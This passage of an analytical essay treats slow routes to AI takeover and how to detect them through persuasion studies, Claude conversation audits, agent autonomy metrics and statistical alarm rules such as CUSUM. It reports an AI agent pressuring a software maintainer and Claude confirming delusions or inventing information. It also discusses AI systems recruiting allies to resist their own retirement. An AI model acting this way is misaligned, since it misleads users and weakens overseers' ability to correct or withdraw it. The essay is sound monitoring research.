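| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. All the debaters chose the proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI conversations from the same experiment, coaching reduced AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. They also estimated each human's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average.

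Most of the AI systems' lead seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the AI systems to human length and speed eliminated their lead over the coached debaters and cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

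This suggests that developers could monitor the number of claims in a transcript, which software can count without anyone surveying the user. The count would be a rough guide at best, because a good answer to a question about pensions also contains many claims, and the correlation comes from conversations in which one person was trying to change the other's mind.

In September 2026, the researchers ran a follow-up they had not preregistered. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points.

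The follow-up roughly measures how reversible the AI's effect is. About 86 per cent of the effect faded without anyone trying to undo it, so a single conversation seems to be a poor way to change minds permanently. This is less reassuring for the ministry, because its officials consult their adviser repeatedly.

### Why this does not give a population trend

It is tempting to take the 12.9 points, multiply by the number of people who use chatbots, and conclude that public opinion must be moving. A population trend depends on several things that the experiment did not measure. Suppose that a share *p* of adults have one persuasive AI conversation about a proposal in a year. Let *d* be the share of those conversations that push towards the proposal minus the share that push against it, and let *e* be the part of the effect that lasts. Average opinion then moves by roughly

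*p* × *d* × *e*

If a fifth of adults have such a conversation, and 60 per cent of the conversations favour the proposal and 40 per cent oppose it, then *p* and *d* are both 0.2. With a lasting effect of 1.9 points, average opinion moves by less than 0.08 of a point, a change that no ordinary opinion poll could detect.

If every adult has ten such conversations in a year, all leaning the same way, and each adds another 1.9 points, average opinion moves by 19 points. Nobody has shown that repeated conversations add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future research. But the experiment is compatible with both results, because it estimates *e* for one conversation and doesn't measure *p* or *d*.

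Even *e* may not hold in ordinary use. The researchers instructed their AI systems to argue for one side, and an adviser that leans only slightly would probably have a smaller effect each time. The participants had agreed to a paid study, and people rarely spend 14 minutes discussing one policy with a stranger. Some AI conversations will also replace an equally persuasive article or conversation with a colleague, which reduces the net effect further.

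Rerunning the experiment every year with the same proposals and the newest models would measure the trend in AI systems' ability to influence opinions. Analysts would still need to estimate separately how often the systems influence opinions and in which direction.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had chosen to have with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

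The study looked for "situational disempowerment", which means that a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. Transcripts seldom show what the user did next, so the study mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard with only four levels, because a conversation that a human considered moderate could be graded severe and still count as agreement.

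Severe cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion, invented information or did something similar made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions were less common, though each kind still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for these problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

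The paper also reports how disempowerment potential changed over time. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase.

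Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the rise. Newer models may have behaved differently, and the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have been leaving ratings. For example, if better models gave people fewer plain errors to complain about, personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if nothing about them had changed. For now, the rise is mainly a reason to keep measuring.

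Most of the distortion also differed in kind from the ministry adviser's. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought. One user might become surer that a neighbour was spying on them and another that they were a prophet, and these errors do not add up to a shift in any one direction. In the formula, *d* could be close to zero while many individuals were badly misled. A slow takeover by persuasion would need to shift many people's beliefs in the same direction, and the number of distorted conversations can rise or fall without such a shift.

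Some evidence suggests that people reward this behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A ministry that tuned its adviser on user satisfaction should worry about roughly this effect. But the researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to predict which answers people will like. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

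A more basic limitation for studying slow change is that Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. An official who moved half a point every month for three years would appear in their data as a series of unremarkable conversations.

### Counting an AI system's allies

Recruitment should be easier to observe than persuasion, because allies have to do something. People might act for an AI system, for instance by running errands or keeping a copy of it going after its developer has withdrawn it. They might pay more for it than for an equivalent product. They might also campaign for it, which produces signatures, donations, lobbying disclosures and letters to regulators. Analysts should count these actions separately, since a signature takes a few seconds and a lawsuit can take years.

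The best-known example so far concerns GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The six months between the first and last attempts to withdraw the model might be the interesting figure for warning purposes. It resembles a measure of reversibility because it is how long a developer took to remove a system that people wanted to keep. It is a poor measure because OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for waiting, and one case can't show a trend. But developers retire models regularly, so somebody could record for each one how many people objected, how many paid to keep it and how long the withdrawal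 took.

The users were attached to a product, as people have been to cancelled television programmes, and they organised themselves, so none of this is evidence that a misaligned system recruited them. The campaign does show that people will defend a model in public and that a large company may give way to them, both of which a recruiting system would need.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to a regular measurement of attachment, which they graded on the same four-level scale. Severe attachment, in which users' sense of who they are has become tied to the AI, occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. They also examined 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic relationships were also common. Some had written "memory files" to preserve their partner's identity between sessions, and were distressed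 at the thought of losing it. The vast majority were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented.

Measuring attachment gives at most a count of potential allies. An analyst would also want to know how many would act if the system asked, and the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is relevant. Participants talked to Claude or to one of 18 professional fundraisers and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Claude raised 21 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the fundraisers raised 7 pence more. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

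That experiment involved a pound and a well-known charity, so it may be weak evidence about larger sacrifices or about an AI system seeking support for itself. Researchers could adapt the design by having a model ask participants to sign a petition against its own retirement. They could tell participants afterwards what the experiment was about, and repeat it with each new model.

Counting approaches that the AI system initiates would be even more informative. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a real software maintainer. Developers hold the records needed to count such approaches, perhaps per million hours of agent work. A rise in that rate would better indicate recruitment than any number of petitions, because it would not include people who had simply grown fond of a product.

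Another weakness of petitions is that a count of supporters might include some who do not exist, because AI systems can write letters and sign up for websites. This problem is likely to get worse.

### Delegation in the software records

Delegation leaves more records than the other two routes, and AI companies have begun to publish some of them. Nearly all the detailed figures come from software development, where AI agents are most common. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as write text.

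Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of nearly a million single actions by agents that other firms had built on Claude. One measure was the length of a Claude Code turn, which is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in every thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

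The growth did not come in jumps when new models appeared, so Anthropic concluded that part of it came from users' growing trust and ambition, and that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. If so, delegation could increase quickly without any new model. But the series is hard to use for warning. A faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less independent. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone was delegating less, because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and people had come back from their holidays to more routine projects.

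A more useful figure from the same study is how often users let Claude Code work without approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. This is a small-scale example of creeping delegation, in which users gradually check less as they come to trust the tool.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. This seems plausible, so a rise in automatic approval does not by itself show a loss of control. A company using the approval rate as a warning would need to publish the interruption rate next to it. The worrying pattern would be approvals rising while interruptions fell, although that could also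 mean that the agent was making fewer mistakes. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session did fall, from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

In the sample of single actions, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself made these judgements from limited context. The second figure covers only the reversibility of individual actions. Even if the retailer could cancel each of its system's orders the next morning, it would still need eighteen months to rebuild its purchasing department.

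Other series are broader and cruder. Anthropic reported in a later study of Claude Code that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5 per cent of the public code changes on the site, about 2.6 million a week. Anyone can check public activity on GitHub, unlike figures from inside a company. But a person may have requested, read and approved a change that an agent wrote, so the count measures the work AI does and only indirectly the decisions it makes.

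These numbers can also go down. Anthropic classifies conversations on its consumer service as automated, when the user hands Claude a task to complete, or augmented, when the two work on it together. In November 2025, Anthropic found that the automated share had fallen by 4 percentage points to 45 per cent, after rising above the augmented share in its previous report. The company had changed the product in the meantime, which raises a separate question of measurement. Still, a rise in a measure is better evidence if the measure can also fall, and this fall offers some support for Jedlička's point that trends in technology sometimes reverse.

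### Who leads the research at an AI company

The figure that comes closest to measuring creeping delegation is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic reported the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI systems' actions and how the company divides its computing power.

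That is an average increase of more than four percentage points a month. Two readings aren't enough to project that rate forward to 100 per cent in early 2028, because they could reflect a steady rise, a single jump when a better model arrived, or a rise that had already begun to slow.

The interpretation also depends on what "leads" means. Claude did this work under human supervision, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported that none of it was fully autonomous. A researcher who sets the goal and reads the result might still be effectively in charge, or might be approving work they no longer understand.

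Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate the contribution of a system very like itself, or misidentify who decided what. If the error stayed the same from month to month, the ratings could still show the right direction of change, even though their level would be wrong. But if the company replaces the rating model with a newer one, part of any change in the ratings may come from the replacement. People outside Anthropic could check a random sample of the ratings by hand, which would help with both problems.

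As of early November 2026, Anthropic seems not to have published a reading later than August's. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of the speed of the company's AI progress "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

A study of Anthropic's own workforce that autumn pointed in the same direction as the index. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and staff had begun to build tools for monitoring the agents instead.

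That last measure is worth tracking regularly. If reading all the output took half of each working week, people could in principle still do it, though they would have much less time for other work. They could not keep up if each week's output took two weeks to read, whatever the company's policy on human oversight. The measure is also easier to verify than a judgement about who leads, since it requires only the quantity of output and a reading speed.

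Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior roles made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical job openings. Managers were putting less emphasis on technical expertise and more on judgement. This may be a sensible response to better tools, but it could also be an early sign of declining reversibility, because a company that hires fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people in five years.

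### An outside check on the numbers

In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers were still in control and mainly used the models as research assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

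This is hard to reconcile with Claude leading a quarter of the work, unless "leads" means something fairly modest, perhaps doing most of a task under supervision.

Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is much larger than 1.9, but the two numbers measure different things, since a company can write code far faster and still wait for experiments to finish. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are bad at estimating such effects. Similar doubts apply to the 12-fold figure, which came from informal polls and interviews.

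METR had access to evidence that was not made public. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

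### Which quantities are missing

The published series look like this when sorted by what they measure.

| Series | Publisher | Latest reading | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift after one AI conversation, in points out of 100 | Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 at once, 1.9 after 5–10 months | Strength and persistence of one push | Paid volunteers, and AI told to persuade |
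| Severe distortion of beliefs, as a share of Claude conversations | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% (December 2025) | Rate | No common direction, and no tracking of users |
| Severe attachment, as a share of Claude conversations | Sharma and colleagues | Over 0.01% (December 2025) | Rate | No evidence that the AI sought it |
| Claude Code sessions without step-by-step approval | Anthropic | 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones (early 2026) | Total, within one product | Mostly programmers |
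| R&D Automation Index, as a share of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Total, within one company | Rated by the company's own models |

The delegation series are the most usable, but they cover the organisations most enthusiastic about AI. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Retail purchasing, hospital rotas and ministerial briefings would barely appear. Anthropic may be an early example of what other employers will do, as Wilmers and colleagues suggest, or it may be unrepresentative because its staff are AI researchers.

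For persuasion, the missing measurement is which way models' answers lean. A developer could put the same few hundred contested questions to its models every month and publish the direction and size of any lean, and outsiders could do much of this themselves. To find out whether users' views were shifting the same way, researchers would need to survey the same people for years and ask a random group of them to go without AI advice for some of that time. That would be expensive, and the volunteers might use AI anyway. For recruitment, nobody seems to keep a public record of whether campaigns on behalf of AI systems were started by people or by the systems.

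None of the delegation series includes the time an organisation would need to take its work back. Companies could measure this by practising. The retailer might switch its system off for ten product lines for a week each year, have people do the buying, and record how long they took and what went wrong. It could also count the employees who had placed an order unaided in the past twelve months, which would cost almost nothing. A small exercise would probably make the task look easier than it is, because the company could borrow buyers from its other lines and its competitors would not be trying to hire the same people.

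## Adding up small changes

Suppose an analyst did record all these quantities every month. In a typical month most of them would change slightly, none by enough to alarm anyone, so the analyst would take no action. After three years the accumulated change might be large.

Cold War analysts also had trouble adding up small changes, in reports rather than figures. Grabo thought that crises usually build up over many months and that daily intelligence reports handled them badly. Writers of these reports look for fresh items that make a good story. They tend to leave out signs that are weak, contradictory or several weeks old, so their readers can't tell how much has already accumulated.

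The warning method also favoured fast threats. Analysts dropped some of the slowest preparations from their indicator lists because nobody could say whether, for example, a long programme of submarine building had anything to do with a war years later. Grabo advised that if an adversary seemed to be in no hurry, analysts would usually be right to see a gradual build-up of strength rather than preparation for an early attack. This was sensible advice for people worried about the next few months, but on a slow route to AI takeover the gradual build-up is the danger.

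Her remedy was the chronology. An analyst lists every fact, rumour or oddity that might bear on an attack, by the date it happened rather than the date somebody reported it, and need not show that the entries are connected. After some months, it may become obvious that several preparations began in the same week. She considered the chronology the most useful technique in the field and believed few analysts used it because it took so much work.

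The alternative is to count each piece of evidence only after it has been confirmed. Analysts who tracked enemy units worked this way. They would not accept that a regiment had moved until they had identified and located it. After two North Vietnamese regiments arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, these analysts took ten months to accept their presence. North Vietnam's public statements about call-ups also made it fairly plain that it was expanding its army, but analysts confirmed the individual units only months, and in some cases years, later.

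Critics complained that chronologies linked events merely because they happened at the same time. Grabo replied that after a crisis, people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than they had at the time. Her reply is weaker than it sounds, because people mainly look back like this after a crisis has happened, and few would compile a chronology of a quiet year to see how many ominous patterns it contained. Anyone who adds up weak signs needs to know how large a total could arise by chance, a problem factory statisticians have worked on since the 1920s.

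### One reading or a running total

Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked on telephone equipment, introduced the control chart in that decade. An inspector plots one measurement at a time and raises an alarm if it is too far from normal, usually by three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their average. Where only a rise is worrying, only readings at least three standard deviations above normal trigger the alarm. Because the inspector judges each reading on its own, twelve in a row could be 2.5 standard deviations above normal without an alarm.

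A cumulative indicator, which is a running total of change since a fixed starting point, would make such a run obvious. The British statistician E. S. Page published a version for noisy data in 1954, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *k*)

In this formula, *x*ₙ is the reading in month *n*, in standard deviations above normal, and *S*ₙ is the running total after that month, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance *k* every month keeps small random rises from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, *h*. The "max" keeps the total from going below zero. Without it, a few years of low readings would push the total well below zero, which could conceal a later rise.

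In an invented example, an insurer records the share of claims that its AI system settles without a person reading them. In the starting year, the share averages 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It then rises by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.2 percentage points, every month, with no random variation. The analyst keeps the starting year as the baseline throughout, and sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5.

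| Month | Reading | Reading minus *k* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The CUSUM alarm comes in month 15, when the system settles 23 per cent of claims by itself. The single-reading rule triggers an alarm in month 30, at 26 per cent. No reading up to month 15 is more than halfway to the single-reading limit.

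Another common method is the exponentially weighted moving average. Each month's average might combine one-fifth of the new reading with four-fifths of the previous average, so older readings gradually count for less. This average varies only a third as much as single readings, so the alarm level can be 1.0 instead of 3. In the insurer's case, the alarm would come in month 14. The difference from CUSUM is trivial, and analysts would gain far more from using either method than from choosing the better one.

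A running total is more useful when the change is slow. If the insurer's figure rose by 0.02 standard deviations a month, CUSUM would raise an alarm after almost four years and the single-reading rule after twelve and a half. If it rose by a whole standard deviation a month, the single-reading rule would raise an alarm in month 3, one month before CUSUM.

### Noise and false alarms

Real figures are noisy. A hailstorm or a new claims form might push the insurer's share up for a month before it falls back. A rule that is sensitive to small changes will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing lasting has happened.

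Statisticians compare rules by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long while everything is normal and short once something has changed. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL, gives the calculation for a single-reading chart with limits three standard deviations above and below normal. If readings follow a bell curve, 0.135 per cent of them exceed the upper limit by chance and as many fall below the lower one, so there is one false alarm every 370 readings on average.

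JMP, which makes statistical software, published average run lengths for both rules, again with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5. In each row, the true level jumps by the stated amount and stays there.

| Size of the jump, in standard deviations | Single-reading rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
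| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With these settings, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule and detects small changes much sooner. With monthly readings, CUSUM would take about ten months to detect a jump of one standard deviation, while the single-reading rule would take more than three and a half years. The single-reading rule is slightly quicker to detect a jump of three standard deviations, so an organisation worried about both sudden and gradual change could sensibly use the two methods together.

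The figures are for charts that also give an alarm when readings fall. An analyst interested only in rises would get about half as many false alarms, or roughly one in 930 readings with CUSUM. A staff that took monthly readings of 123 measures, the number of indicators on the National Indications Center's list, would get a false alarm about every eight months. The number of readings before a false alarm also varies a great deal around its average. When SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM chart on a process that never changed, half the false alarms came within 255 readings.

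Noise also narrows the gap in the insurer example. If each month's reading includes independent random variation of one standard deviation, a high reading can reach the single-reading limit by chance long before the trend does, and one is more likely than not to have done so by month 19. Noise brings the CUSUM alarm forward by much less, typically to between months 11 and 15. The advantage of CUSUM would therefore be perhaps four to eight months, at most about half of what the noise-free example suggests. That could still matter to a company whose experienced staff were leaving.

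Analysts can get earlier alarms if they accept more false ones. Lowering *h* from 5 to 4 would advance the insurer's noise-free alarm by one month. By a standard approximation, it would also produce a false alarm about every 170 readings instead of every 465, which seems too large an increase for one month's earlier warning.

The allowance *k* involves a similar choice. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give the usual advice, which is to set *k* at half the size of the jump the chart should detect. On a slow route the level keeps rising, so there is no single jump to plan for. Halving *k* to 0.25 would bring the insurer's alarm forward to month 12, but false alarms would come about every 70 readings. Raising *h* to about 8.5 would make them as rare as before, but it would also move the alarm back to month 16, with no net gain.

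All these run lengths are valid only if one month's random variation is independent of the next month's. Business figures often fail this condition because busy months tend to follow busy months. False alarms will then be more frequent than the published tables show. The tables also require enough observed normal months to know the average and standard deviation. Many measures of AI use are only a year or two old, and some were rising from the start.

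The insurer's managers might not need a chart, since they presumably decided that the system should settle more claims. A running total is more useful for something that should stay level, such as the lean of an AI adviser's answers. Random variation in monthly tests of that lean could hide a slight drift for years. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* describes the method as suited to this kind of small, gradual shift.

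### A cumulative rule for democracies

Political scientists already use a cumulative rule for one kind of slow power grab. In many countries, elected governments have weakened courts, newspapers and elections through small, often lawful steps, and there may be no coup. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores every country from 0 to 1 each year on its Electoral Democracy Index. The scores rely on experts' ratings, which some scholars dispute.

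V-Dem researchers look for episodes of autocratisation, meaning sustained declines in democracy. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) define these episodes in the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*. A possible episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in one year, but it counts as an episode only if the total fall is at least 0.10. It ends if the score goes five years without another fall of 0.01, rises by 0.03 in a single year, or rises gradually by 0.10 over five years. The researchers chose five years because that is the usual gap between elections. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* uses the same values of 0.01 and 0.1.

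If a country loses 0.02 a year, an analyst could attribute any single year's fall to error in the ratings, and a yearly comparison that ignored changes below 0.05 would never register the decline. The rule would register it, because after six years the losses add up to 0.12, well over the required total.

Until 2024, the institute's annual reports compared each country's latest score with its score ten years earlier. This comparison also captures gradual decline, but the result depends heavily on the starting year. A country that gained 0.10 in five years and lost it in the next five would appear unchanged, while the episode rule would show the steady decline in the second five years. The rule also lets researchers separate ongoing declines, as in Hungary, from those that have recently ended, as in Türkiye.

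A yearly comparison is enough to detect a sudden fall. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the United States' score on a related measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, fell by 24 per cent in one year.

The episode rule gives warnings slowly. Researchers cannot confirm an episode until the total decline reaches 0.10, and only then do they date its start back to the year the decline began. In the country that loses 0.02 a year, they would learn only after five or six years that an episode had begun in the first. The V-Dem Institute counted 44 countries in such episodes in 2025 but warned that the number could grow later, as its count for 2021 had. The institute deliberately sets high requirements to avoid mistaking rating errors for real decline. It partly makes up for the delay with a watchlist of countries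 that seem close to qualifying, which in 2026 included Bulgaria, Portugal and Namibia, according to Democracy Without Borders.

The rule also misses the slowest declines. A country whose score fell by 0.009 every year for twenty years would lose 0.18 and never enter an episode, because no single year's drop would reach 0.01. Anyone adapting the rule to AI should probably also compare scores with a fixed starting year to catch such declines.

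An episode can also end because the decline has gone as far as it will go. The V-Dem Institute considers the episodes in Russia and Türkiye finished because both countries have become stable autocracies. A rule that tracks only change would then show nothing further, as happened with the retailer once it had no product lines left to hand over.

V-Dem's researchers had a long historical record to work with. The peer-reviewed article *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2024) identified 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, counting moves towards democracy as well as away from it. According to Our World in Data (2026), only about 32 per cent of these led to a change between autocracy and democracy. The rest either stopped short or took place in countries that were already on the side they were moving towards. Even a confirmed episode is therefore weak evidence of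 how it will end. Nobody has a comparable set of past cases for AI influence, so an analyst who copied the values 0.01 and 0.10 for the insurer's claims would be guessing.

### Combining different signs

A running total adds up one measure over time. Analysts can also combine many measures at one moment, for instance in a weighted index. To build the index, they convert each measure to standard deviations above its own baseline, multiply it by a weight that reflects its importance, and add the results.

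If the measures are independent, their random variations partly cancel out, so the average of twenty measures varies far less than a single measure does. Suppose that twenty equally weighted measures are each 0.7 standard deviations above normal, which would be unremarkable for any one of them. Their average is also 0.7 above normal, but that is about 3.1 of the average's own, smaller standard deviations. The average would set off a single-reading alarm even though each of the twenty measures is well below the alarm threshold.

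An index can also hide a decline in one measure. If the retailer gave equal weight to unapproved spending, staff interruptions and the number of experienced buyers, improvements in the first two could cancel out the loss of its last experienced buyers. There is no agreed way to set the weights. Whoever publishes such an index should publish the separate measures too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is a more principled way to combine signs. Analysts start with the odds that the threat is real and multiply them by the diagnosticity of each new observation, meaning how much more likely the observation is if the threat is real than if it is not.

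Suppose analysts start with a 1 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 99, that AI systems are quietly gaining a hold on a country's institutions. They then make twenty independent observations, each 1.1 times as likely if this is happening as if it is not. One such observation would raise the probability to about 1.1 per cent, a change too small for anyone to report. All twenty together multiply the odds by 1.1^20, or about 6.7, which raises the probability to about 6 per cent. It would take 49 such observations to raise it above 50 per cent.

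A rise from 1 to 6 per cent in the probability of a catastrophe might justify much further investigation. But the result depends heavily on the diagnosticity of 1.1, which the analysts have to estimate. If the true value were 1.05, twenty observations would give under 3 per cent, and if it were 1.2 they would give 28 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether a rise in unapproved purchases was 1.05 or 1.2 times as likely under a slow takeover as without one. Small errors in the estimates multiply together just as the evidence does. Grabo similarly complained that statistical methods in intelligence made poor data look more accurate than they were.

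Analysts also have to count the signs that fail to appear. Suppose that each of twenty signs has a 55 per cent chance of appearing if the threat is real and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. A sign that appears then has a diagnosticity of 1.1, and one that doesn't appear has a diagnosticity of 0.9. If ten appear and ten do not, the probability of the threat falls slightly, from 1 per cent to 0.9. An analyst who collected only the ten that appeared would think it had risen to about 2.6 per cent. Grabo thought probabilistic methods might lead analysts to neglect such absences. She also insisted that analysts separate signs known to be absent from those on which they had no information. For AI, most signs that would be found in private business records would currently fall into the second group.

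She described two attempts to apply Bayes' rule to past crises. For Korea in 1950, the evidence available by mid-November gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention. She believed that the analysts who had done the most research would have given higher odds at the time without the formula, perhaps 5 to 1. For Cuba in 1962, the odds in mid-September were more than 3 to 1 against the Soviet Union installing strategic missiles. They were even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered the missiles. Twelve independent observations, each with a diagnosticity of 1.1, would produce roughly the same shift.

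The Cuban result is encouraging because no single report had settled the matter. However, researchers did both exercises after the event, and Grabo warned that such studies tend to leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts faced at the time. She also expected that analysts who disliked the answer would lower their estimates until the answer felt right. In favour of the method, she cited university experiments in which people who used Bayes' rule usually reached higher probabilities than people who relied on intuition. If that holds for slow threats too, analysts who judge a long series of weak signs by intuition would tend to underestimate what the signs add up to.

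### One fact counted twenty times

The figure of 6 per cent also depends on the twenty observations being independent. If all twenty repeat a single fact, they count as one observation, and the probability is about 1.1 per cent. If they come from four separate facts, each counted five times, the probability is about 1.5 per cent.

Signs can move together and still count as independent here, provided the threat is producing all of them. Good indicators should move together in this way. Grabo observed that one major national decision usually leads to activity in many fields, and she used chronologies to trace scattered events back to the date of a probable decision. The multiplication gives the wrong result when something other than the threat moves several signs together.

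Different signs of AI influence are likely to share causes. When a developer releases a better model, people may let it work longer without supervision, approve more of its actions automatically, consult it about more personal matters and grow more attached to it, all within a few weeks. These changes would appear as signs on all three slow routes, though the cause could be an ordinary product improvement. A few developers also supply a large share of the market, so the ministry's adviser and the retailer's purchasing system might run on the same model, and one flaw in its training could affect both.

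The measurements may also share errors. Claude models did the grading for Sharma and colleagues and for two of Anthropic's own measures, so switching to a stricter grading model could shift unrelated series at the same time, even if nothing in the world had changed.

News also adds repetition. One incident can produce a company statement, a dozen articles and a paragraph in several think-tank reports, and a careless analyst might count each as a separate sign. Grabo complained about such repetition in the Cold War, when analysts already struggling to read everything received many situation reports that repeated 48-hour-old information.

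Correlation damages a weighted index just as badly. The twenty measures were each 0.7 standard deviations above normal. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always move together), their average would be only about one of its own standard deviations above normal, compared with 3.1 when they were independent. The twenty measures would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more of the same kind would hardly help.

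Nobody seems to have published estimates of how strongly indicators of AI influence are correlated. Until then, analysts could group signs by likely cause and count each group roughly once. Listing the signs in date order would help, because it makes a cluster of changes in the week of a model release easy to spot. Grouping may discard some evidence, since five signs with a common cause can still be slightly stronger evidence than one. In the example, the right answer would probably lie between 1.1 and 6 per cent, which is an uncomfortably wide range.

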